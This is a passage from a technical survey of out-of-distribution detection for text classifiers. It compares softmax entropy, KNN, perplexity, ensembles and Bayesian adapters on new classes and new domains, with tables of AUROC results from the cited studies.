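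$$\text{AUROC} \le \int_0^1 \min(u+t,\,1)\,du = \frac{(1-t)^2}{2} + t(1-t) + t = 1-\frac{(1-t)^2}{2}.$$

The first two terms of the sum are the area from $u=0$ to $u=1-t$, and the third is the area from there to 1.

| Total variation distance $t$ | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 0.9 | 0.995 |

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, present the same bound for distinguishing text by language models from text by people. The best possible detector ranks texts by how much more likely they are under one distribution than the other. It reaches the maximum difference of $t$ at one threshold, but its whole curve matches the bound only in special cases, not for any two distributions as they say. In one such case, $t=0.2$, a fifth of the texts in each group could not have come from the other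 group, and the remaining ID and OOD texts have the same distribution. AUROC is then exactly 0.68.

In a more realistic case, suppose a third of a newspaper's training headlines are about sport. Half of the headlines from an unseen health section are obviously about medicine, and the other half, such as "Striker out for six months after surgery", read exactly like sport headlines. The total variation distance is then 2/3, which limits the AUROC to at most 94%. The best possible detector would rank the medical headlines first, the sport-like ones second and the political and business ones last, for an AUROC of 92%. To catch the sport-like health headlines, it would have to flag every sport headline as well.

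This limit applies to judging one text at a time. Chakraborty and colleagues show that if independent texts are known to come from the same source, the distance between the two possibilities approaches 1 as the number of texts grows. A maintainer looking at a day's sport-like headlines might therefore notice that too many mention surgery, even though no single headline is suspicious.

### What the text contains and what the classifier keeps

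The same bound applies to the classifier's internal representations. A network computes the feature vector from the text, the probabilities from the feature vector and the entropy from the probabilities. None of these steps can make two distributions easier to distinguish, because any set of feature vectors corresponds to a set of texts, and so on down the chain. Therefore

$$t_{\text{entropy}} \le t_{\text{probabilities}} \le t_{\text{features}} \le t_{\text{texts}}.$$

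If $t_{\text{texts}}$ is small, the text doesn't contain enough information, and neither a larger model nor a human reader could do much better. If $t_{\text{texts}}$ is large but $t_{\text{features}}$ is small, the network discarded information that was in the text. If only $t_{\text{entropy}}$ is small, the information is still in the features, and a different score might recover it.

Li and colleagues' clearest example of discarded information is a network trained to recognise cats, aeroplanes and trucks. It reached 95% accuracy, but its feature vectors for photographs of dogs overlapped almost completely with those for cats. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, where 50% is chance. The photographs contained enough information to tell dogs from cats, since people can do it easily. But fur, ears and four legs are enough to separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks, so the network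 did not have to learn finer features. Training it to recognise foxes as well might have required features that also separate dogs from cats.

The features may have contained more information than the 53.7% AUROC reflects, because a different score might have done better on the same vectors. To better estimate what features contain, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle" on features from ImageNet models. The oracle is a linear classifier that learns from labelled ID and OOD features, which a real detector wouldn't have. Even so, it couldn't fully separate the harder OOD sets. With new ImageNet classes as the OOD data, it fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC for the largest model they tested. They call this shortfall irreducible, but a nonlinear classifier might reduce it.

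Information can also be lost between the features and the logits. A feature vector has several hundred numbers, but the probabilities of a three-class classifier depend on only two differences between logits. Changes to the feature vector that leave those differences the same don't affect entropy. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, propose that small weights in trained image networks weaken some features that help little with the known classes but would help reveal unknown ones. They improved detection by combining the features before and after this weakening. *Adapting Feature Attenuation to NLP* raises the same possibility for the output layers of text transformers.

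Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) provide the best evidence for text on what happens to the information, in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on some classes from four datasets and used the remaining classes, or requests annotated as unknown, as OOD text. They compared MSP with KNN and averaged AUROC over five runs.

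| ID texts | MSP | KNN on fine-tuned features | KNN on features before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuffPost news, 5 classes | 75.1% | 84.8% | 65.9% |
| AG News, 4 classes | 64.8% | 75.9% | 69.3% |
| Assistant requests (ROSTD), 12 intents | 75.4% | 99.7% | 96.9% |
| Assistant requests (CLINC), 150 intents | 95.7% | 97.5% | 82.8% |

On ROSTD, the classifier retains the information needed to separate unknown requests from known ones almost perfectly in its fine-tuned features, but MSP ranks a quarter of the known-unknown pairs in the wrong order. The unknown requests lie outside the training clusters but too far from a decision boundary for MSP to catch them. On the two news datasets, KNN improves on MSP by about 10 points but still falls 15 to 24 points short of perfect separation. Overlap in the features, ambiguity in the texts and a weakness of KNN may each account for some of that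 shortfall, but the experiment can't separate these causes.

Training on labels can also help a detector. On all four datasets, KNN (last column) did better after fine-tuning, by 19 points on the HuffPost classes. Chen and colleagues plotted the feature vectors and found that fine-tuning gathered the known classes into tight clusters and pulled unseen classes away from them. Learning what separates the known classes can therefore help to separate new ones, at least if the new classes differ in similar ways. Fine-tuning has the opposite effect when only the background of the texts changes. In the dogs example, the known classes were so unlike each other that the network could separate them without learning how similar animals differ.

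### Why softmax scores still do well on benchmarks

One reply to Li and colleagues is that softmax scores do detect OOD inputs. If entropy were unrelated to whether an input is OOD, its AUROC would be about 50%. Pearce and colleagues report results from 75% to 99% across image datasets and networks, and they find that methods designed to capture epistemic uncertainty usually add only 1 to 5 points. Li and colleagues also call MSP highly competitive.

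These results show that label uncertainty and OOD uncertainty are correlated, which is enough for a useful detector, but not that the correlation is equally strong for every kind of input. Pearce and colleagues attribute it to unfamiliar inputs usually lacking the features of the known classes. If they are right, the correlation should be weakest for new classes that share those features. Pearce and colleagues tested only unrelated datasets, and they warn that softmax confidence may do worse on other kinds of OOD data.

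Calling a detector "competitive" also compares it with other detectors, some of which have the same weakness. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on the news classes, energy's AUROC was within 3 points of MSP's, and both were far below KNN's.

Softmax scores also improve as classifiers do, which is a stronger point in their favour. Li and colleagues compared 54 image models and found that MSP's AUROC rose almost linearly with ImageNet accuracy, up to about 75%. Above that, the pretraining data mattered more, and MSP did especially well if that data included the supposedly new classes. Text classifiers may benefit in the same way. A transformer pretrained on millions of pages has probably been exposed to most of the subjects that a benchmark holds out, so its features are likely to be richer than those of a network trained only on images of cats, aeroplanes and trucks.

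Li and colleagues also conclude that using a supervised classifier for detection is fundamentally flawed. That goes further than the text evidence supports, because a fine-tuned classifier's features can separate unseen classes very well, as on ROSTD. Their criticism of entropy is harder to answer, because if the classifier gives two texts the same probabilities, no threshold or rescaling can separate them. An engineer who expects new classes similar to the existing ones should hold back a few of the closest training classes and measure entropy's AUROC on those.

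## When the task stays the same and the domain changes

A near-OOD text can also belong to a familiar class but come from a new source, like a restaurant review given to a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews. Holding out classes during training doesn't test this case, because the classes stay the same. Softmax scores are often worse at detecting these texts than texts from unseen classes, and probability theory gives a reason to expect this. But the classifier may still label the restaurant review correctly, so it's unclear whether a detector should flag it.

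### Why the background cancels out

The argument comes from *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*. As before, a text $x$ consists of semantic features $\phi_s$, which help to decide the label $y$, and background features $\phi_b$, which are independent of it. Suppose that the two sets of features are also independent of each other within each class. Bayes' rule then gives

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(\phi_b)\,p(\phi_s \mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(\phi_b)\,p(\phi_s \mid y')\,p(y')} = \frac{p(\phi_s \mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(\phi_s \mid y')\,p(y')}.$$

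The factor $p(\phi_b)$ appears in every term, so it cancels. A film review and a book review with the same words of praise get the same label probabilities, however rare the word "book" was in training. Entropy and MSP depend only on those probabilities, so a change in the background alone can't affect either score. The probability of the text itself, $p(x)=p(\phi_s)\,p(\phi_b)$, includes the background factor, so a model that estimates $p(x)$ can be used to detect the change.

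The argument concerns the true probabilities, which a trained classifier only approximates. Training doesn't teach the classifier how to treat a background it has never seen, so its confidence may rise or fall arbitrarily there. Real domains also rarely differ in background alone. For example, a classifier trained on film reviews has had little chance to learn that "delicious" is praise in a restaurant review. We should therefore expect weak detection of a new domain, but not an AUROC of exactly 50%.

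### A simulation with 200 features

Arora and colleagues first tested the argument on artificial data, where they could calculate the exact probabilities. Each "text" is a list of 200 numbers drawn from one of two Gaussian clusters, one per class. The semantic features average +1 in one class and −1 in the other, while the background features average 0 in both. The best classifier gives every background feature a weight of zero.

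One simulation modeled a new domain by adding a constant to all the background features. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) couldn't detect the change, however large the constant, but the density $p(x)$ could.

The simulation of new classes used 40 semantic features and varied how many the ID and OOD data shared. (The paper defines a larger "overlap rate" as more shared features but then describes it as a stronger shift, so it is safer to interpret the results by the number of shared features.) MSP and density both went from chance with complete overlap to nearly perfect with no overlap. In between, MSP generally did better.

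A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the OOD data contains new classes, so half of the 40 semantic features lose their signal and 20 former background features gain an equally strong one. MSP's AUROC is then about 99% and density's is about 90%, because the classifier gives the background features zero weight, while density adds up the random variation in all 200 features. Now suppose the domain changes instead, adding 0.5 to each of the 160 background features. Density again gets about 90%, but MSP gets 50% because the features that changed have zero weight.

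### Perplexity against MSP

For real text, Arora and colleagues estimated density with a language model, which predicts each token from the ones before it. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on the ID texts without their labels. Their OOD score was perplexity,

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right),$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens. Perplexity is high when the words are hard to predict, and dividing by $T$ avoids the length problem described earlier. MSP came from a RoBERTa classifier of about the same size, with 110 million parameters to GPT-2's 117 million.

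They tested 14 pairs of datasets, two with new classes and 12 that mainly change the domain. Six of the 12 are sentiment pairs, where the classifier has two labels, so entropy would have the same AUROC as MSP. The other six use SNLI, MNLI and RTE, which contain sentence pairs labeled by whether one sentence follows from the other.

| Training data | New domain | MSP's AUROC | Perplexity's AUROC | Accuracy on training domain | Accuracy on new domain |
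|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | IMDB | 66.2% | 97.9% | 93.8% | 92.0% |
| SST-2 | Yelp | 57.5% | 98.7% | 93.8% | 94.4% |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 82.6% | 96.9% | 95.5% | 89.2% |
| IMDB | Yelp | 67.1% | 77.9% | 95.5% | 95.4% |
| Yelp | SST-2 | 85.9% | 98.9% | 98.2% | 88.9% |
| Yelp | IMDB | 61.8% | 86.6% | 98.2% | 93.2% |
| SNLI | RTE | 78.7% | 94.6% | 90.1% | 67.5% |
| SNLI | MNLI | 75.6% | 96.7% | 90.1% | 77.9% |
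| RTE | SNLI | 45.1% | 81.2% | 75.1% | 82.0% |
| RTE | MNLI | 55.5% | 81.4% | 75.1% | 77.3% |
| MNLI | SNLI | 56.1% | 75.7% | 84.8% | 80.4% |
| MNLI | RTE | 76.5% | 68.0% | 84.8% | 76.5% |

Perplexity did better than MSP in every pair except MNLI with RTE, but MSP did better on new classes. For held-back HuffPost headlines, MSP reached 78.9%, compared with 60.2% for perplexity. A headline from a new section of the same site is written in much the same language as the others, so its perplexity under a language model is similar.

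The domains differ clearly in their wording, despite the low MSP figures. Arora and colleagues' word-based detector, described earlier, separated all 12 pairs with an AUROC of at least 96.7%, though it needed labelled examples of both groups. Much of the difference in wording doesn't reach the classifier's output.

MNLI allows a test with less variation because its sentence pairs come from several genres but share one task and set of labels. Arora and colleagues trained a classifier on each of five genres (fiction, government documents, the magazine *Slate*, telephone conversations and travel guides) and tested each classifier on the other four. Across the 20 pairs of training and test genres, MSP's AUROC ranged from 45.3% to 59.2%, and perplexity's from 60.6% to 92.7%. These results are close to what we would expect from the cancellation argument.

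### The same sentiment datasets in another study

Baran and colleagues ran the same six sentiment pairs and also tested KNN, the distance-based score that did well on their news benchmark.

| Training data | New domain | MSP, Arora and colleagues | MSP, Baran and colleagues | KNN, Baran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | IMDB | 66.2% | 83.2% | 87.2% |
| SST-2 | Yelp | 57.5% | 75.7% | 87.8% |
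| IMDB | SST-2 | 82.6% | 85.3% | 97.8% |
| IMDB | Yelp | 67.1% | 76.0% | 97.5% |
| Yelp | SST-2 | 85.9% | 91.6% | 98.5% |
| Yelp | IMDB | 61.8% | 79.5% | 84.7% |

MSP looks weaker in one study, where it averages 70%, than in the other, where it averages 82%. Random variation in training is unlikely to explain the largest differences, since the standard deviations across Baran and colleagues' seeds were at most 3.3 points. Baran and colleagues don't seem to have trained more accurate classifiers either, because their accuracy was almost identical to the other study's on SST-2 and slightly lower on IMDB and Yelp.

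Besides the longer training described earlier, the test texts may have helped. Baran and colleagues' version of SST-2 has about 68,000 items averaging under ten words, while other researchers use a version with fewer than 10,000 sentences that are about twice as long on average. The larger version evidently includes phrases cut from those sentences. If Baran and colleagues split it at random, pieces of the same sentence could have landed in both the training and test data, making the classifier unusually confident on ID texts. That could raise AUROC for the two SST-2 classifiers, but it can't explain the 18-point difference for Yelp and IMDB.

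A third study, Chen and colleagues' 2023 work on fine-tuning, supports the lower figures. They paired SST-2 with IMDB in both directions and did the same with two collections of toxic and harmless comments, one from Twitter and one from Wikipedia. MSP's average AUROC was 65.5% over these four pairs, compared with 77.8% on new classes. Perplexity scored higher than MSP on the four pairs, at 74.3%, but lower on new classes, at 61.0%. Arora and colleagues found the same reversal.

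In principle, the cancellation argument need not apply to energy, because energy also depends on the overall level of the logits. Energy had been clearly better than MSP on tweets and held-back headlines, but its AUROC was slightly lower than MSP's in all six of Baran and colleagues' pairs. If a two-label classifier's logits add up to roughly zero, as the pattern in trained output layers described earlier would imply, energy depends only on the gap between them and carries the same information as MSP.

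### Has anything gone wrong?

The SST-2 classifier correctly labeled 94.4% of Yelp reviews and 93.8% of its own test sentences. Arguably, nothing failed and MSP should have stayed high. Arora and colleagues similarly note that a well-calibrated model should be confident about OOD texts that it labels correctly.

Their table supports this reading. In five of the 12 pairs, accuracy fell by more than six points in the new domain, and MSP's AUROC was between 75.6% and 85.9%. In the other seven pairs, accuracy fell less or rose, and MSP's AUROC was between 45.1% and 67.1%. The *Slate* classifier was more accurate on all four other genres than on its own, and MSP's AUROC was below 50% every time. MSP seems to respond to how hard the texts are for the classifier, and only incidentally to their domain. The 12 pairs reuse six datasets, so they are weaker evidence than 12 separate experiments.

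However, accuracy on the training domain can be a misleading standard. A classifier trained on Yelp reviews got 1.8% of them wrong, while the SST-2 classifier got 5.6% wrong, about three times as many. The change of domain increased errors, but comparing the SST-2 classifier's accuracy on the two domains hides this because Yelp reviews are easier to classify.

The SNLI classifier's accuracy fell by 22.6 points on RTE, so about a third of its answers were wrong. Part of that fall reflects RTE's difficulty, since even a classifier trained on RTE reached only 75.1%. But users receive the wrong answers whatever the cause, and MSP was a poor warning sign. A confidence threshold high enough to catch 95% of the RTE pairs would also have flagged 61.4% of ordinary SNLI pairs.

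More recent work shows that confidence can fail even as a guide to errors. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large to tell human writing from language-model text. They trained on nine of ten subject domains, tested on the tenth, and repeated this for each domain. The labels and the set of language models stayed the same. Across 10,000 test texts, the classifier gave one of its two labels a probability of at least 95% for 99.4% of the texts, but only 69% of these confident answers were right. It confidently labelled 3,019 of the 5,000 human texts as machine-written.

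Entropy would have caught almost none of these mistakes at an ordinary threshold. With two labels, a top probability of 95% corresponds to an entropy of 0.2 nats, and a threshold there would have flagged only about 60 of the 10,000 texts. A much lower threshold might have separated some of the errors, but Shen and colleagues don't test that. Within each held-out domain, the classifier still ranked machine texts above human ones fairly well, with an average AUROC of 93.4%. The main fault was that its probabilities had shifted towards "machine" for all texts, and a developer who knew about the new domain could partly correct that shift.

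### Texts built to cause mistakes

Arora and colleagues also tested the detectors on challenge sets, which researchers design to expose shortcuts a model has learned. HANS, for example, contains sentence pairs that share most of their words but in which the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. "The banker near the judge slept" doesn't imply "The judge slept". In ordinary training data, shared words often signal that one sentence follows from the other, so a classifier that relies on them will give wrong answers on these pairs with high confidence.

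| Training data | Challenge set | MSP's AUROC | Perplexity's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Reviews minimally edited to reverse the sentiment | 63.7% | 53.5% |
| MNLI | HANS | 55.0% | 98.3% |
| MNLI | Added negation | 60.5% | 44.5% |
| MNLI | Repeated phrase added to the first sentence | 51.6% | 19.6% |
| MNLI | Spelling errors | 57.7% | 43.9% |
| MNLI | Short phrase added to the second sentence | 61.7% | 42.4% |
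| MNLI | Antonyms | 55.3% | 4.5% |
| MNLI | Numerical reasoning | 75.8% | 27.5% |

MSP is close to chance on most of these sets, even though they are designed to make such classifiers fail. The cancellation argument needs a qualification here, because a feature that a person would call background can still affect the classifier's probabilities. Word overlap doesn't decide whether one sentence follows from another, but it helped predict the label during training, so here it makes the classifier more confident.

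Perplexity also fails on every set except HANS. On the antonym set, the challenge pairs almost always had lower perplexity than ordinary pairs. They repeat nearly all of their words, and language models give repeated text a high probability. Someone could therefore evade a perplexity detector by adding repetition.

Perplexity can also fail on ordinary text. With thresholds that accepted 95% of ID comments in Chen and colleagues' toxicity data, it missed 94.5% of the OOD comments when the training data came from Twitter and 96.8% when it came from Wikipedia. Random scores would miss 95%. MSP missed 89.8% and 96.3%, respectively. The advantage of perplexity on the sentiment and inference pairs doesn't carry over to every change of domain. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, 2024) compares a text's likelihood under a fine-tuned language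 model with its likelihood under the original, which may reduce the effect of text that is predictable under any language model.

### Whether training removes the domain

The cancellation argument applies to the output probabilities, but the feature vector might still record the domain. At several points while fine-tuning RoBERTa on SST-2, Chen and colleagues tested how well a simple classifier could use feature vectors to predict a sentence's length and to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. Both tasks became harder as fine-tuning went on, and so did detecting IMDB reviews by their distance from the training texts. The features seem to lose general properties of language that don't help with sentiment.

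*Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) found the same trade-off. With IMDB as the training data and SST-2 as the new domain, fine-tuning RoBERTa lowered KNN's AUROC from 96.7% to 86.5%. For held-back news classes, fine-tuning raised it from 81.6% to 92.5%.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical reason in *Domain Feature Collapse*. They treat training as a trade-off that rewards a feature vector for containing information about the label and penalises it for containing information about the input in general. If all the training data comes from one domain, recording the domain is penalised but not rewarded, so the ideal feature vector contains no information about the domain.

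Real networks don't compress their inputs that thoroughly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't measure the lost information directly, but their experiments suggest that the loss is partial. They fine-tuned image classifiers on single-domain collections, such as satellite photographs and tissue samples. With a ResNet-50, MSP's average AUROC was 87.4% on images from other domains and 78.3% on held-back classes, so the other domains were still easier to detect. But KNN on a pretrained network without fine-tuning reached 99.6% on the other domains, so the fine-tuned classifiers left much of the information in the images unused. The images from other domains also belonged to none of the training classes, which should have made them easier to detect than a restaurant review is for a film-review classifier.

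Classifier size may also matter. Arora and colleagues repeated the IMDB and Yelp test with RoBERTa-large, and MSP improved enough to close the gap with perplexity. They speculate that a larger model keeps some background features. However, Shen and colleagues found that RoBERTa-large's confidence in new domains was badly misplaced. For images, *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) reports that detectors added to an already trained classifier do poorly on small domain changes. On larger changes, most have an AUROC of about 74% to 76%.

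### Should a detector flag a domain the classifier handles well?

Benchmarks differ on whether a familiar task in a new domain counts as out-of-distribution. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes a "full-spectrum" image benchmark that counts altered images of known classes as in-distribution, so flagging one is an error. Arora and colleagues' domain pairs treat text from the new domain as out-of-distribution, so a detector should flag it. Perplexity's 98.7% on Yelp reviews is excellent by their standard, but it would mean many false alarms by the full-spectrum standard.

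Chen and colleagues favour rejecting such texts where mistakes are costly, arguing that accuracy tends to drop significantly in a new domain. It does so in only some of the 12 pairs above. Uppaal and colleagues describe the alternative, selective prediction, in which the system answers as many inputs as it can, from any domain, while keeping its accuracy high. They consider abstaining on every out-of-distribution input more conservative and better suited to high-risk uses.

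Whether it is worth flagging every text depends on how many mistakes human readers would catch. If a team sent them 1,000 Yelp reviews, they would find about 56 errors by the SST-2 classifier. With 1,000 RTE pairs, they would find about 325 errors by the SNLI classifier. Perplexity was high for both datasets, so the team couldn't use it to distinguish the two cases, but it could do so by labelling a random sample from the new source. With 200 labelled texts and an accuracy near 94%, the margin of error is about three points, which is small enough to rule out an accuracy of 67.5%.

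Arora and colleagues suggest that adapting the classifier may be more useful than detection when only the background changes. But adaptation usually requires examples from the new domain, so someone must first notice the change. Shen and colleagues adapted a version of their detector with ten labelled examples per class from each new domain and combined it with the original. With thresholds that misclassified 1% of human texts as machine-written, this raised the share of machine texts caught from 58.8% to 69.0%. An alarm for new domains can therefore be useful even if the classifier's labels are often right, provided that it prompts a check of the new source and doesn't automatically reject every text from it.

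## Averaging the predictions of several models

Fine-tuning involves random choices, and the training data determines only how a classifier should treat similar texts. Two equally accurate classifiers may therefore disagree about an unfamiliar text, even if each is confident. To use this disagreement, a system can collect several predictions for each text, average the probabilities and compute the entropy of the average. In most experiments that report near and far inputs separately, this improves detection more for the far inputs.

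### Where the predictions come from

An ensemble is a set of classifiers trained separately on the same data with different random seeds. Each classifier assigns a text a probability for every class, and the system averages each class's probability across the classifiers.

Monte Carlo dropout gets several predictions from one classifier. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, so that the network can't depend too much on any one of them. Developers normally disable it after training. If they leave it on, each run on the same text uses a different random subset of units and gives a slightly different prediction.

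Bayesian methods estimate a probability distribution over the weights, called the posterior, instead of a single best set. Each set of weights drawn from the posterior gives another prediction. A full posterior for a large transformer would be enormous, because the number of correlations grows with the square of the number of weights. Researchers therefore often restrict it to a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small trainable correction to a fixed pretrained weight matrix $W_0$:

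$$W = W_0 + AB.$$

Here $A$ has only $r$ columns and $B$ only $r$ rows. With $r=8$, the correction to a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix has 16,384 trainable numbers instead of about a million. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (Dubovik, Marszałek and colleagues, 2026) reduces this count to 64 by fixing $A$ and $B$ and training only an $r$ by $r$ matrix between them. One of the paper's methods, SWAG, records how the trainable weights move late in training, fits a normal distribution to them and draws new weights from it.

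### What averaging adds to entropy

As explained earlier, the entropy of the average prediction is the average entropy of the individual predictions plus the mutual information $I$, which measures their disagreement. If $M$ classifiers give a text the distributions $p_1,\dots,p_M$, and $\bar p$ is their average, then

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_k p_{m,k}\log\frac{p_{m,k}}{\bar p_k}.$$

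The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of one classifier's distribution from the average. It is never negative, so the entropy of the average can't be lower than the average entropy.

| Two classifiers' predictions | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
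| (0.98, 0.02) and (0.98, 0.02) | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0 |

In the first row, each classifier is fairly confident, and more than half of the total entropy comes from their disagreement. In the second, both are undecided. The third row could represent an article from an unseen health section that both classifiers label as sport, and averaging leaves its entropy unchanged.

Averaging also raises the entropy of ID texts on which the classifiers disagree. It improves detection only if it better separates OOD texts from ID texts, which can happen when the classifiers disagree more about the OOD texts.

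### Tests on text classifiers

Lafage and colleagues compared a single BERT classifier with dropout and an ensemble on their SST-2 test. They averaged the results over the near texts, which also express sentiment, and the far texts.

| Method | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Single classifier | 70.2% | 70.6% |
| Dropout | 72.2% | 67.4% |
| Ensemble of three classifier heads | 74.8% | 62.7% |

To save computation, Lafage and colleagues fine-tuned one BERT and trained three output classifiers, or heads, on top of it, instead of using three complete models. All three heads receive the same feature vector for a given text, so averaging their predictions can't separate two texts with identical feature vectors. Averaging can help when a feature vector lies outside the training clusters, because the training data doesn't determine exactly where the decision boundaries run there.

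The combined averages don't show whether the near or far texts benefited. In a separate image experiment, an ensemble of three complete networks raised AUROC from 78.0% to 78.8% on near images and from 90.8% to 92.1% on far ones. The difference between near and far gains was larger for Hofman and colleagues' ten-network ensemble, described earlier, which gained 0.6 points on near images and 4.1 on far ones.

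Van Landeghem, Blaschko and colleagues (2020) tested unseen classes in text earlier, in *Predictive Uncertainty for Probabilistic Novelty Detection in Text Classification*. They trained small convolutional networks on three datasets and held back one class from each: neutral tweets, film reviews rated 5 out of 10, and Reuters articles about corporate acquisitions. They then measured how strongly each score correlated with whether a text belonged to the held-back class. The table gives the absolute values of the correlations.

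| Score | Tweets | Film reviews | Reuters articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy from one pass without dropout | 0.159 | 0.164 | 0.637 |
| Entropy of the average of ten dropout passes | 0.157 | 0.147 | 0.573 |
| Variance between dropout passes | 0.073 | 0.005 | 0.003 |

Averaging over dropout passes slightly weakened the correlation between entropy and novelty on all three datasets. Variance, which, like mutual information, measures disagreement, was almost unrelated to novelty on two of them. In another version of the network, which also learned to estimate noise in the data, variance had a much higher correlation on the Reuters articles, at 0.464, but entropy reached 0.612.

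These networks are much simpler than BERT, and a correlation depends on the proportion of OOD texts in the test, so the figures aren't comparable with AUROCs. But they show that repeated predictions from a standard method don't always help with a missing class.

### Small and large shifts in a language model

*Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, 2025), a master's thesis at Imperial College London, measured near and far detection separately in a larger model, IBM's 3-billion-parameter language model Granite 3.1. (Albus Yizhuo Li, who wrote the thesis, is not the first author of the paper by Li and colleagues.) Some of the model's layers contain 40 small subnetworks, called experts, and a router selects eight of them for each token.

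In the thesis, Granite was fine-tuned on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about elementary science. The OOD score was the entropy of the model's next-token prediction over its whole vocabulary at the point where it gives its answer. Two sets of school science questions, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, represented a small shift, and questions from medical entrance exams and professional law represented a large one. All four sets use the same multiple-choice task as the training data, so they differ from it in domain rather than by adding new classes.

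The best Bayesian version replaced the router's fixed scores for the experts with a normal distribution whose mean and correlations depend on the token. It drew several sets of scores, averaged the resulting routing probabilities and then selected the experts. A simpler version applied dropout to the router.

| OOD questions | Plain model | Dropout router | Best Bayesian router | Gain over plain model, in points |
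|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (small shift) | 61.1% | 61.1% | 61.3% | 0.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (small shift) | 68.7% | 69.7% | 71.3% | 2.6 |
| Law (large shift) | 78.3% | 80.2% | 84.3% | 6.0 |
| Medicine (large shift) | 76.2% | 79.3% | 85.3% | 9.1 |

The Bayesian router improved the average AUROC by 1.4 points on the small shifts and by 7.6 on the large ones, which widened the gap between them from about 12 points to more than 18.

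Each OOD set had 500 questions. With a similar number of ID questions, an AUROC near 61% has a standard error of almost 2 points. Testing both models on the same questions makes the estimate of their difference somewhat more precise, but the gain on ARC-Easy is still negligible. The gains on law and medicine are too large to dismiss as sampling error. However, some of the improvement may come from the extra round of fine-tuning that the Bayesian routers received, since the thesis has no control that received the same training without the Bayesian change.

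Better calibration did not solve the problem of detecting inputs close to the training data either. With the best router, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy on OpenBookQA fell from 25.2 points to 1.5, but the model's entropy still barely distinguished these familiar questions from ARC-Easy questions.

This method averages the routing decisions inside the network and produces one final prediction. Unlike a usual ensemble, it has no set of final predictions from which to compute mutual information. Li's thesis also tested the variance of the router's scores as an OOD signal. With the best router, this variance gave AUROCs of 60.9% and 70.9% on the small shifts and 83.4% and 84.4% on the large ones, slightly below output entropy each time.

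### Total entropy or mutual information

In theory, mutual information should be the better score, because it leaves out the ambiguity that gives some ID texts high entropy.

Dubovik and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. They trained RoBERTa-large to judge whether English sentences are grammatically acceptable, then used two OOD sets from other tasks, sentence pairs from a paraphrase test and film-review sentences from SST-2. The "small" adapters in the table are the ones with fixed $A$ and $B$.

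| Adapter | Score | AUROC on paraphrase pairs | AUROC on film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Entropy | 67% | 75% |
| Small | Entropy | 70% | 84% |
| Small, Bayesian | Total entropy | 73% | 74% |
| Small, Bayesian | Mutual information | 58% | 64% |
| Ordinary, Bayesian | Total entropy | 44% | 48% |
| Ordinary, Bayesian | Mutual information | 43% | 45% |

For the small Bayesian adapter, mutual information was 15 points worse than total entropy on paraphrase pairs and 10 points worse on film reviews. Dubovik and colleagues found that most of the separation came from the average entropy, the supposedly aleatoric part. That name can be misleading, because average entropy measures the uncertainty of each classifier's predictions, which may come from unfamiliar text as well as ambiguous text. Mutual information subtracts average entropy from total entropy, so it can discard evidence that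 a text is OOD.

They credit both Bayesian learning and the small adapters for better detection, but the table supports the credit to the adapters more clearly. Making the small adapter Bayesian raised AUROC by 3 points on paraphrase pairs but lowered it by 10 on film reviews.

Higher entropy on OOD text is not enough to detect it, as the ordinary Bayesian adapter shows. Its average entropy was 0.36 nats on paraphrase pairs and 0.43 on film reviews, compared with 0.02 and 0.05 for the ordinary adapter without Bayesian training. But its entropy also rose on ID sentences, so its AUROC was below 50% on both sets. Although the adapter without Bayesian training was extremely confident on all the texts, small differences in its confidence still separated OOD from ID text better.

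Mutual information can do better than this. Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera (2026), in *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA*, used it as the OOD score for RoBERTa-large classifiers. With three sentiment datasets as ID text and AG News as OOD text, their method's average AUROC was 79% to 81%, depending on the amount of training data. With AG News as ID text and SST-2 as OOD text, it was 83% to 90%. Both OOD sets are far from the training data, since their texts come from a different task.

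Their method chooses the prior, which is the assumption made before training about how large the adapter's corrections are likely to be. The prior affects how widely the posterior's predictions vary. On the sentiment tasks, their prior gave a higher AUROC in all 34 runs than the one chosen by marginal likelihood, a standard measure of how well a Bayesian model accounts for its training data. But on AG News, marginal likelihood did best with the largest training set, 4,096 examples. A poor result for mutual information may therefore be due as much to a poor posterior as to a problem with the score.

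Kuśmierczyk and colleagues left the plain classifier out of this comparison because it has no posterior, and so no mutual information. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether ordinary entropy would have done as well. An engineer who already has several predictions per text can compute both scores and compare them on held-back classes.

### Why the models make the same mistakes

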